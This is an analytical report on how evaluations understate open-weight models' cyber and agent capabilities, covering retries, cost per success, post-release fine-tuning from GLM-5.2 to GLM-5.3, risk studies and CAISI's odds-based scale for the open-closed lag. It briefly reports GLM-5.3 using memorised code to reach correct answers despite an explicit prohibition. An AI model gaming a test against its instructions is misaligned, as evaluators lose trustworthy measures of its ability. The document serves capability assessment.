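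McFadyen and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. The ten shorter runs counted as a success if any of them found the answer:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 |
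| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 |

Splitting the token budget into shorter runs helped most on questions that a model answers without tools. On the three benchmarks with tools, it helped only near the maximum budget, because each shorter run needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of the six did worse. Long runs probably matter even more for an attack chain like "The Last Ones", since each restart loses every completed step, but the study did not test splitting on cyber tasks.

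Attempts can also affect each other outside the test. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, a failed first attempt might lead someone to fix the weakness or block the attacker, making later attempts less likely to succeed. But an attacker can move to a different target, and a cheap model makes it affordable to try many.

Retries help only if someone can recognise a success, which is often easy in cyber tasks. In AISI's capture-the-flag and range experiments, the harness showed the model whether it had completed the task. A user who asks a medical question has no such signal, so HealthBench's 28-point gain overstates how much ten attempts would help in practice.

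Scores that count any success are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. One success in two attempts would suggest a more dependable ability than one in fifty, which would suggest luck. McFadyen and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two independent runs.

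### Cost per success

Irregular proposed cost per success as a measure that accounts for both price and reliability. It is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p.

At $1.19 per range run, V4 Pro could succeed only once in 71 attempts and still match the cost per success of a model that costs $85 per run and always succeeds. GLM-5.2, at $46 per run, would need to succeed 54% of the time. But a low price helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, and AISI has reported no completed run of "The Last Ones" by either model.

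Cost per success also depends on the budget for each attempt. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, it first falls as the budget grows and then rises. Very short runs rarely succeed, so almost all the money goes on failures. Very long runs waste money on agents that have already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the task. Testers can use the low point to choose a budget, but that budget minimizes cost per success and doesn't measure the most the model can do.

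In AISI's hypothetical model, a larger token budget raises both the success rate and the cost per success. If tokens cost $0.20 per million and every attempt uses its full budget, a 2-million-token attempt costs $0.40 and succeeds 5% of the time, so each success costs $8. A 50-million-token attempt costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, so each success costs about $33. The short attempts cost less per success because they succeed mostly on easy tasks. Someone who needs a particular hard task done may have to pay for the long ones.

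Long attempts were still fairly cheap in the experiments. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost up to $20 for most hard challenges and close to $100 for a few. Testing becomes expensive when such runs are repeated across many tasks and models. An attacker with one target doesn't have to do that, and can afford a much larger budget per attempt than testers used for a published score.

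## Score gains from fine-tuning after release

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can train them further, in addition to using larger budgets and better harnesses, which leave the weights unchanged. Z.ai showed how much further training can add when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, five weeks after the date on CAISI's GLM-5.2 report. Z.ai says the two models share a base, and in its own tests GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Few others with the weights have Z.ai's data, hardware and staff, so the achievable gain depends heavily on who does the training.

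### What further training changes

Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and work as an agent. Anyone who trains the published weights further can use the same two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example transcripts, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

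Some of an agent's gains from fine-tuning require little new knowledge. A model that knows how to fix a bug still fails if it writes malformed commands or calls a tool that the harness doesn't have, as Qwen3.8-27B did in Goose. Training on good transcripts can correct that without teaching the model anything about software. Training can also make a model more persistent, so that it checks its results and keeps working after an error. Skill in a particular domain usually takes more training, because the model needs practice on many different tasks.

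Reinforcement learning also needs some initial successes. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts, compared with 15% for a model that solves it 1% of the time. If every attempt fails and the checker only reports pass or fail, training has nothing to reinforce. It therefore works best on tasks that the model already solves occasionally. Partial credit and easier versions of a task can help with harder ones.

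### Tasks, hardware and staff

Z.ai's training shows what a large effort involves. SiliconANGLE reports that GLM-5.3 practised complex coding tasks, some lasting days, on simulated developer workstations. AI agents modelled these workstations on real software projects and wrote exercises for each one. A separate "judge agent" confirmed that each exercise had a solution before GLM-5.3 attempted it, which kept Z.ai from wasting compute on impossible tasks. Automated pipelines generated the reward signal.

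The checker also has to avoid rewarding shortcuts. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a warning from Irregular's researchers that rewarding correct answers regardless of how a model reached them could reinforce rule-breaking. Someone has to read transcripts and fix the checker when a model finds a shortcut.

Standard full fine-tuning takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores gradients and other running values alongside the weights. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 512 GB, or seven graphics processors with 80 GB each. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and would need about 12,000 GB, or about 150 such processors, before counting memory for the text it processes. Training a small add-on while leaving the original weights fixed takes far less memory, but GLM-5.3's weights alone still need ten processors,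 even when stored at 8 bits each.

Generating training attempts can cost more than updating the weights. At the prices UK AISI used for GLM-5.2, an attempt of 50 million tokens costs about $23, so 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $370,000. A company with its own hardware would pay less, and most training tasks are much shorter. Long tasks are still expensive to train on, as they are to test, because each attempt uses so many tokens.

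AI agents may reduce the need for skilled staff. PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can post-train smaller models, and GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on it in Z.ai's tests. An amateur could eventually hand part of the engineering to a model, but would still have to pay for the hardware.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training but gives no figure for compute or cost. The base model is already partly prepared for agent work before post-training. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on this family of models, describes base training on 27 trillion tokens, followed by a middle stage that extended the context from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens with long examples of agent work.

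These are some of the results on the card:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Who ran the test | Same setup for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | Z.ai | Not stated |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | Z.ai | Not stated |
| ExploitGym, 2-hour limit | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | Z.ai | Not stated |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0% | 88.2% | Z.ai | No |
| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | 59.9% | 73.0% | Benchmark's official service | Apparently |
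| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1508 | 1769 | Artificial Analysis | Apparently |

ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 capabilities on each task. If the capabilities count equally, GLM-5.2 demonstrated an average of about four per task and GLM-5.3 nearly nine. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% therefore doesn't mean that it built a complete exploit for 54.4% of the vulnerabilities.

According to the card, the cyber gains were "emergent" and came faster than Z.ai expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The surprise may have been how far the gains extended into building exploits.

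On CyberGym, the new post-training raised GLM-5.2's score by 7 points, much less than the roughly 40 points added by a larger token budget. SaferAI measured 76.2% at the larger budget on a subset of the tasks, close to Z.ai's baseline of 77.2%, which makes that baseline credible. The post-training gain was larger on ExploitBench, at 30 points, but GLM-5.2 had little room left to improve on CyberGym. Post-training removed about a third of its remaining failures on CyberGym and about 40% of the missing credit on ExploitBench, so the two gains are closer in relative terms than in points.

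### How much of the gain came from the test setup

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the one case in the table where the harness clearly changed. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 in Claude Code but compared it with GLM-5.2's score in Terminus-2. The gain falls from 7.2 points to 5.5 points (about five tasks) if the baseline is GLM-5.2's apparent Claude Code score of 82.7%.

For ExploitBench, the card says that GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code with at most 300 rounds of interaction, but it doesn't say how GLM-5.2 ran. The card's scores for GLM-5.2 (24.4) and Kimi K3 (32.2) match the 24% and 32% in the joint UK and US assessment that NIST published before GLM-5.3 came out. Either Z.ai's setup gives almost the same results as the institutes', or Z.ai took the older models' scores from elsewhere, in which case GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 may have run in different harnesses.

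The way Z.ai combined runs could matter more than the harness. It tested each task in three "revisions", apparently repeated runs, and gave GLM-5.3 credit for a capability if it appeared in any of them. Suppose a model has the same 23% chance of showing each capability in each run, and the runs are independent. Its combined score over three runs would be:

1 − (1 − 0.23)³ ≈ 54%

If GLM-5.2's 24.4% were an average of single runs, combining runs could in theory produce the whole increase. The true effect would be much smaller, because a model tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks each time. Z.ai also says it followed the benchmark's official settings, so it may have scored GLM-5.2 the same way, but it isn't clear from the card how the baseline was scored.

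ExploitGym avoids this problem because Z.ai counted a single run of each of its 869 tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 3.6 times as many tasks as GLM-5.2 with a 2-hour limit and 3.3 times as many (130 to 39) with a 6-hour limit. Some of this gain could still come from faster output. Z.ai adjusted the time limits to each model's typical output rate, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. If the models spent all their time writing, GLM-5.3 could produce about 830,000 tokens in 2 hours, while K3 would need almost 6 hours. At roughly equal token counts, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and K3 solved 70, compared with 105 and 36 when both had a 2-hour limit. The card gives no speed for GLM-5.2, so its comparison with GLM-5.3 can't be corrected in the same way.

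The last two rows of the table are the cleanest evidence of a general improvement, because the same outside evaluator scored both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. GDPval-AA compares models' work in pairs and rates the models on a scale like the one used in chess. GLM-5.3's lead of 261 points means its work should win about 82% of comparisons with GLM-5.2's.

### Outside tests of the cyber gains

Outside testers support the claim of a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This evaluation is the closest to a replication of Z.ai's ExploitBench result. Fasano and colleagues note that in September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They reached a similar view of its exploit-building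 ability in Anthropic's tests, although Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.2 completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 recovered from failed approaches and coordinated work across several simulated machines. If Irregular used a similar harness both times, the earlier failures were not due to a fixed limit of the base model. Irregular attributed those failures to weak execution, which training on long tasks should reduce.

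The improvement is weaker evidence of a narrowing gap between open and closed models than it seems, because developers of closed models post-train too. On ExploitBench, the two leading closed models in Z.ai's table scored 78.0% and 76.5%. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on an index from the research group Epoch AI. UK AISI had estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for earlier open models. The two estimates use different methods, so they can't show whether the lag grew, but they give no sign that GLM-5.3 closed it. GLM-5.2's July score was far below what its base model could support, but the published gap may still have been about right as a comparison of two developers' finished products.

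GLM-5.3's scores also don't directly measure what an outsider could have done with GLM-5.2. Z.ai may have repeated the post-training from the base model, using data it hasn't released. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in July had the finished model and would have had to build their own tasks and checkers.

### The weights since August

Z.ai initially withheld GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cyber ability. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they have been on Hugging Face since 28 August. The licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that it requires a safety review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. Individuals, start-ups and most companies can therefore train it further without a review.

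The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 quantised (compressed) versions but only three fine-tunes. Private fine-tunes don't appear there, so the true number of fine-tunes is higher. Memory requirements explain much of the imbalance. Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for running the model at 217 GB, or little more than 2 bits per parameter, and training takes many times more.

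Waiting seven weeks and downloading GLM-5.3 was a much cheaper way to get a better model than training GLM-5.2 further. A tester who estimates what small groups can do with an open model should therefore allow for the developer's next release as well as the groups' own fine-tuning.

### Companies that train other companies' models

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and released it in March 2026. Cursor reported 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with the 50.8% that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. Each company ran its own test, so part of the 11-point difference may come from differences in setup. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in several programming languages, the scores were almost the same (73.7% for Composer 2 and 73.0% for Kimi K2.5). Cursor said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the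 final model's compute, which would mean that Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model had. That is far more than most people mean by fine-tuning.

INTELLECT-3 (2025), from the US start-up Prime Intellect, allows a better controlled comparison. Prime Intellect started from the base model of GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai had already post-trained, so the two finished models differ only in their post-training. In Prime Intellect's tests, INTELLECT-3 led Z.ai's version by 6.0 points on AIME 2025 (88.0 to 82.0) and 7.8 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (69.3 to 61.5). On GPQA, it led by only 1.1 points (74.4 to 73.3). An outsider can evidently improve on the developer's post-training. However, none of these tests requires an agent to work through a long task with tools, so they provide little evidence about agent scores.

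DeepSWE-Preview (2025), from the Agentica project and Together AI, is smaller and easier to interpret. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software tasks, using 64 H100 processors for six days. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% in the same harness, so the training accounts for the increase. But the starting score was low. GLM-5.2 has less room to improve because CAISI already measured it at 75.3%, and it has already had extensive agent training.

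### Two risk studies with different results

Researchers have also fine-tuned open models to estimate the risk of misuse. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve a cyber agent with 8 hours on one H100 processor, or the equivalent. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. With no outside help, the agent's performance rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

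That 40% includes gains from methods other than fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues considered several ways an attacker could use the compute, including repeated attempts, more turns, better prompts and training on the model's own successful runs. The figure is also relative, so a rise from 50% to 70% would count as 40%, although it adds 20 points.

OpenAI got a less worrying result before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imitated a skilled, well-funded attacker. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment, and separately on biology tasks with web browsing. The cyber gains were small, and the fine-tuned model remained behind OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level in both areas.

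The models' starting points explain much of the difference. Qwen2.5-Coder had little training as an agent, so better prompts and a few good examples could correct basic faults. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to reason and use tools, so it had made many of those gains before release. InterCode's tasks were also easier, since they come from a competition for school students. Finally, Wei and colleagues compared an agent with its own earlier performance, while OpenAI wanted to know whether its model would give attackers something new, and an agent can make a large relative gain on easy tasks without advancing the frontier.

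OpenAI's finding doesn't extend to every model that has already had agent training. GLM-5.2 had plenty, yet the further post-training that produced GLM-5.3 still brought large cyber gains. Z.ai trained a much larger model, on long coding projects as well as cyber tasks, whereas OpenAI's cyber training concentrated on capture-the-flag challenges. The broader training is a plausible explanation for Z.ai's larger gains, but the two companies differed in too many other ways to confirm it. If it is correct, a worst-case study that trains only on the dangerous task could miss gains that ordinary product development will bring anyway.

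### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

A fine-tuned model can improve on a benchmark because it has learned a general skill or because it has become familiar with that benchmark's tasks and format. DeepSWE-Preview's training tasks excluded the software projects used in SWE-bench Verified, so its improvement carried over to unfamiliar code. This is a fairly easy form of transfer because the type of task and the harness stayed the same. Composer 2's results show a large difference on command-line tasks but almost none on multilingual repairs.

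GLM-5.3 improved on a wide range of tests, including office work that has little to do with coding or security. CyScenarioBench provides stronger evidence, because Irregular keeps the scenarios private and Z.ai could not have trained on them. The three completed scenarios provide less evidence about how reliable the new ability is.

Another of Irregular's tests shows that familiarity with code can be mistaken for skill at finding vulnerabilities. Irregular inserted vulnerabilities into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original code can find the inserted fault by comparing the two versions. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited this, but GLM-5.3 still repeatedly reproduced memorised code and used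 it to reach correct answers.

The share of successes that would disappear on unfamiliar code may be lower than 80%, because in some runs the memorised code only supported a finding that the model had already made. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models, but it does complicate the comparison with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share whatever code the base memorised, but further training may have added more, or taught GLM-5.3 to use it better. Either change would raise scores on public code without improving the model's ability to find faults in private code.

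CyberGym is similarly limited because its vulnerabilities are already known. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that when the benchmark's creators looked for new ones, manual review of 759 crashes confirmed only 9 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### From hobbyist to laboratory

The budgets in these cases vary widely. The costs below assume $3 per processor-hour and leave out salaries, failed experiments and the work of building tasks.

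| Type of actor | Case | Score before and after | Did the setup change? | Compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Over 40% relative gain on InterCode CTF | Yes, as part of the method | 8 H100-hours | $24 |
| Small research team | DeepSWE-Preview, Qwen3-32B | 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified | No | 9,200 H100-hours | $28,000 |
| Well-funded start-up | INTELLECT-3, GLM-4.5-Air base | 61.5% to 69.3% on LiveCodeBench | No agent harness | 512 H200s for two months | Up to $2.2 million |
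| Large product company | Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Separate tests | About three times that of the base | Undisclosed |
| AI laboratory | *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.2's base | 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench | Not stated | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss belongs near the bottom of the table, among the efforts with the most skill and resources, although its cyber gains were small. Gains don't rise steadily with spending, because the models started from different levels and the benchmarks differ in difficulty. A hobbyist will probably get the largest gains from a small model with obvious faults, but that model may still be weaker after training than GLM-5.2 without any fine-tuning.

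The two cheapest cases both used models of about 32 billion parameters, so they are a poor basis for predicting gains on models as large and well trained as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. A small team could train an add-on for one of these large models on two rented servers, but none of the cases shows how much that would raise its scores on agent tasks. Composer 2 and GLM-5.3 show that more training can raise the scores of very large models, but both were trained by companies with full training operations.

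## How far published results fall below what the models can do

Larger budgets, better harnesses and fine-tuning have all raised open models' scores, but on different benchmarks, so the gains in percentage points aren't directly comparable. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of an agent's failures, while going from 88% to 98% removes five-sixths. CAISI ranks models on a scale that accounts for this, which also helps show whether extra effort brings an open model closer to the closed ones or only raises its score.

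### CAISI's points scale

The scale comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). A given gain in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which gives a rule for comparing two results:

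points = 400 × log₁₀(odds₂ / odds₁)

In May 2026, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, these scores imply a 76% chance for Opus 4.6 and a 93% chance for GPT-5.5.

CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit a table of results, which in May covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Each domain, such as mathematics or cyber, gets equal weight. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive tasks and used the fitted model to estimate that it would score 32% on the whole set.

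A single score can hide which outcomes a model reached. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not reach arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading closed models reached it in 20 tasks on average. The estimate of K3's cyber ability also has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models, because the institutes based it on ExploitBench alone.

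### From points to months

CAISI converts a model's ability into a lag by finding the date when US models had reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about 8 months earlier. CAISI also fits separate trend lines to the leading US and Chinese models, and the US line is roughly 8 months ahead.

CAISI's figures can be used to convert points roughly into months. If the best US model scored near 800 when GPT-5 came out and 1260 eight months later, the frontier rose by 460 / 8 = 57.5 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin equals about half a month of progress.

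Any conversion of headroom into months is rough, because the frontier didn't rise steadily. Opus 4.6 came out in February with 999 points, so the frontier rose about 33 points a month over the six months before that and about 130 a month over the two months after. A gain of 300 points equals about five months of progress at the average rate, nine at the slower rate and just over two at the faster rate.

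UK AISI matches each open model to the closed models with similar results on its cyber tests and counts the months between their releases. Its lag of 4 to 7 months doesn't necessarily conflict with CAISI's 8 months, because the two figures mostly measure different things. CAISI's figure is for V4 Pro across five domains, while both ends of AISI's range are for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. In CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2, the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on its short tasks.

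For a more recent and more general estimate, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many benchmarks and found the first public closed model to reach each open model's score. The estimates compare as follows:

| Source | Open model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | All domains tested | About 6 months |
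| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3 | General index | 95 days at release |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

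Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report whose figure falls in the same range. AISI's headline range leaves out its worst result, which came from the cyber range. V4 Pro trailed even Claude Sonnet 4.5 there, and that model was released seven months earlier, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months.

The two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ because a lag grows every day until a better open model appears. That growth may also affect the comparison between Barry's estimate and AISI's. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe Barry's 6 to 7 months as the lag of "today's best" open model in late October. If that wording is exact, GLM-5.3's lag was closer to 4 or 5 months when its weights came out in August, about the same as GLM-5.2's.

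### The CyberGym scores in odds

In SaferAI's CyberGym test, GLM-5.2 seemed to catch up a little with GPT-5.5 when both went from 2 million tokens to 50 million. The odds lead to a different conclusion:

| | Solved at 2M | Odds | Solved at 50M | Odds | Gain on CAISI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 101 | 0.58 | 77 of 101 | 3.21 | 298 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 of 101 | 1.24 | 89 of 101 | 7.42 | 310 |
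| GPT-5.5's lead | 19 tasks | 133 points | 12 tasks | 146 points | 12 |

With a budget larger than 2 million tokens, both models' odds of solving a task rose nearly sixfold. GPT-5.5 solved fewer additional tasks because it had fewer left to solve. The gap in ability was 133 points at 2 million tokens and 146 at the larger budget, so the extra tokens didn't help GLM-5.2 catch up. GLM-5.2's score at 2 million tokens was far below what it could do, but there is little sign that it understated the model's ability relative to GPT-5.5.

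With only 101 tasks, these figures have wide margins. A score based on s successes and f failures has a standard error of about 174 × √(1/s + 1/f) points. If the four scores are treated as independent, the 95% margins are:

- 298 ± 106 points for GLM-5.2's gain
- 310 ± 125 points for GPT-5.5's gain
- 12 ± 164 points for the change in the gap

It is therefore well established that published results understate what the models can do, but the effect on their gap with closed models could be anything from a 152-point narrowing to a 176-point widening. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because the models apparently attempted the same tasks at both budgets, so a task-by-task comparison would give a better estimate. AISI's check on its short tasks also suggests that the effect on the gap is small, since the matching closed models stayed the same at 50 million tokens.

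The following table shows what happens to GPT-5.5's lead if a tester gives one model more tokens than the other:

| Who gets 50M tokens | GPT-5.5's lead in points | In months, at 57.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 133 | 2.3 |
| Only GLM-5.2 | −165 | −2.9 |
| Both | 146 | 2.5 |

Someone who reran only the open model could report that it was almost three months ahead of GPT-5.5. With equal budgets, it remains a little over two months behind. That fits SaferAI's conclusion, reported by The Next Web, that GLM-5.2 trails by only a few months.

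The same reasoning applies to the 8-month lag that CAISI reported. If V4 Pro gained 298 points from further elicitation and GPT-5.5 gained nothing, V4 Pro's deficit would fall from 460 points to 162, or 2.8 months. With the same gain for V4 Pro and a 310-point gain for GPT-5.5, the lag would be 8.2 months.

### Why the conversion is only approximate

The formula describes one task, but the CyberGym figures are averages over easy and hard tasks, so applying the formula to them understates gains in ability. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are 400 points below a model's ability and half are 400 points above it. The model solves 91% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. If it gains 400 points, it solves 99% and 50%, or 74.5% overall. Applying the formula to the overall scores gives a gain of only 186 points.

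CAISI's results follow this pattern. Its fitted abilities put GPT-5.5 ahead of V4 Pro by 460 points, but direct conversion gives a lead of about 290 points on CTF-Archive, 260 on both PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 (a test of abstract reasoning), and 70 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI avoids this compression by fitting individual tasks.

The 298 and 310 points are probably too low by CAISI's measure, as are the months calculated from them. Comparing the two gains is more reliable because averaging compresses both, though not necessarily by the same amount. The calculation also treats extra tokens as a uniform gain in ability, although they help a lot on tasks the model was about to finish and not at all on tasks it already solves quickly.

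### Where developers and testers disagree

A developer knows its model best and has every reason to find a setup that suits it, so its scores give some idea of what an outside tester missed. The most useful cases have a closed model for comparison:

| Benchmark | Model | Developer's table | Outside tester | Difference in score | Difference on CAISI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | 73.6% (CAISI) | 7.0 | 69 |
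| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% (CAISI) | 1.8 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GLM-5.2 | 62.1% | About 44% (SaferAI) | 18 | 128 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | About 59% (SaferAI) | 0 | −3 |

The developer's figures for both models on SWE-bench Verified come from DeepSeek, and those on SWE-Bench Pro come from Z.ai's *GLM-5.2-FP8*. SaferAI's figures come from secondary accounts.

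In both tests, the open model's score fell much more than the closed model's when an outsider ran the test. CAISI blames its setup for its low scores on SWE-bench Verified, but it used the same setup for Opus 4.6, whose score fell by less than 2 points while V4 Pro's fell by 7. If weak elicitation of V4 Pro explains the whole difference, CAISI underestimated V4 Pro relative to Opus by about 50 points on this benchmark, or a little under a month of progress.

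Part of the extra 5-point loss could be chance, since it is only about one and a half times its own standard error. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 for GLM-5.2 at almost the same score, which suggests that V4 Pro attempted only about 250 of the full set's 489 problems.

Changing the amount of reasoning can move the score by as much as the disputed scores differ. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 73.6, 79.4 and 80.6, apparently for V4 Pro with increasing amounts of reasoning. The lowest matches CAISI's score, but CAISI used the maximum reasoning setting, so the match is probably a coincidence. It would mean more if long reasoning had made many of CAISI's runs hit the token limit, but CAISI doesn't report how often that happened.

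GLM-5.2's 18-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro is harder to explain. Z.ai ran the model in OpenHands with a prompt tailored to the benchmark and a 400,000-token context window. The prompt could account for part of the difference, but the strongest open models' scores on software repair usually change by only a point or two between harnesses. SaferAI may have tested a subset, as it did for CyberGym. With 100 tasks, the margin of error would be about 10 points, and an unusually hard subset should have lowered GPT-5.5's score too. Other possible explanations include a serving fault and a small token budget that hurt GLM-5.2 more than GPT-5.5.

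Z.ai probably did not test GPT-5.5 itself, which weakens the evidence from that model's matching scores. Z.ai seems to have copied its rivals' scores, because its table gives V4 Pro 55.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, exactly the figure DeepSeek published. Still, GPT-5.5 reached its published level in SaferAI's setup, while GLM-5.2 scored far below its own. This is the best evidence that an outside test put an open model at a disadvantage. If elicitation explained the whole shortfall, the disadvantage would be about 130 points.

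Developers also report different scores for the same weights. Z.ai lists the original V4 Pro at 64% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while a table in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, which accompanies a later version of the model, lists it at 72.1%. According to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases V4-Pro-0813 and open sources Harness v0.1*, DeepSeek used its own harness to get its figures, and its scores for rival models don't always match those published by their developers. A developer's table usually shows its own model under the best conditions, so it is better evidence of what that model can do than of the gap between models.

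### Causes that push scores up

A developer's higher score doesn't prove that the tester elicited the model poorly, because the developer's score may be inflated. The tester's score can also be too high, even with poor elicitation, if inflation raises it more than poor elicitation lowers it.

Contamination means that a model has seen the test tasks, or close relatives of them, in training. CAISI uses PortBench, whose tasks are private, partly to check for this. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 4 points below the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified (75 to 79), but 18 points below it on PortBench (42 to 60). The wider gap on PortBench would be consistent with contamination affecting GLM-5.2 more than Opus.

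Scores from a closed model cast doubt on that reading. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, close to V4 Pro (74% and 44%) and GLM-5.2. GPT-5.4 mini may have the same contamination problem, or PortBench may be better at separating strong models from moderately strong ones. A weakness on longer tasks would also produce this pattern, since translating a whole program takes longer than fixing one bug. Contamination may still be present, but these scores don't establish how large its effect is.

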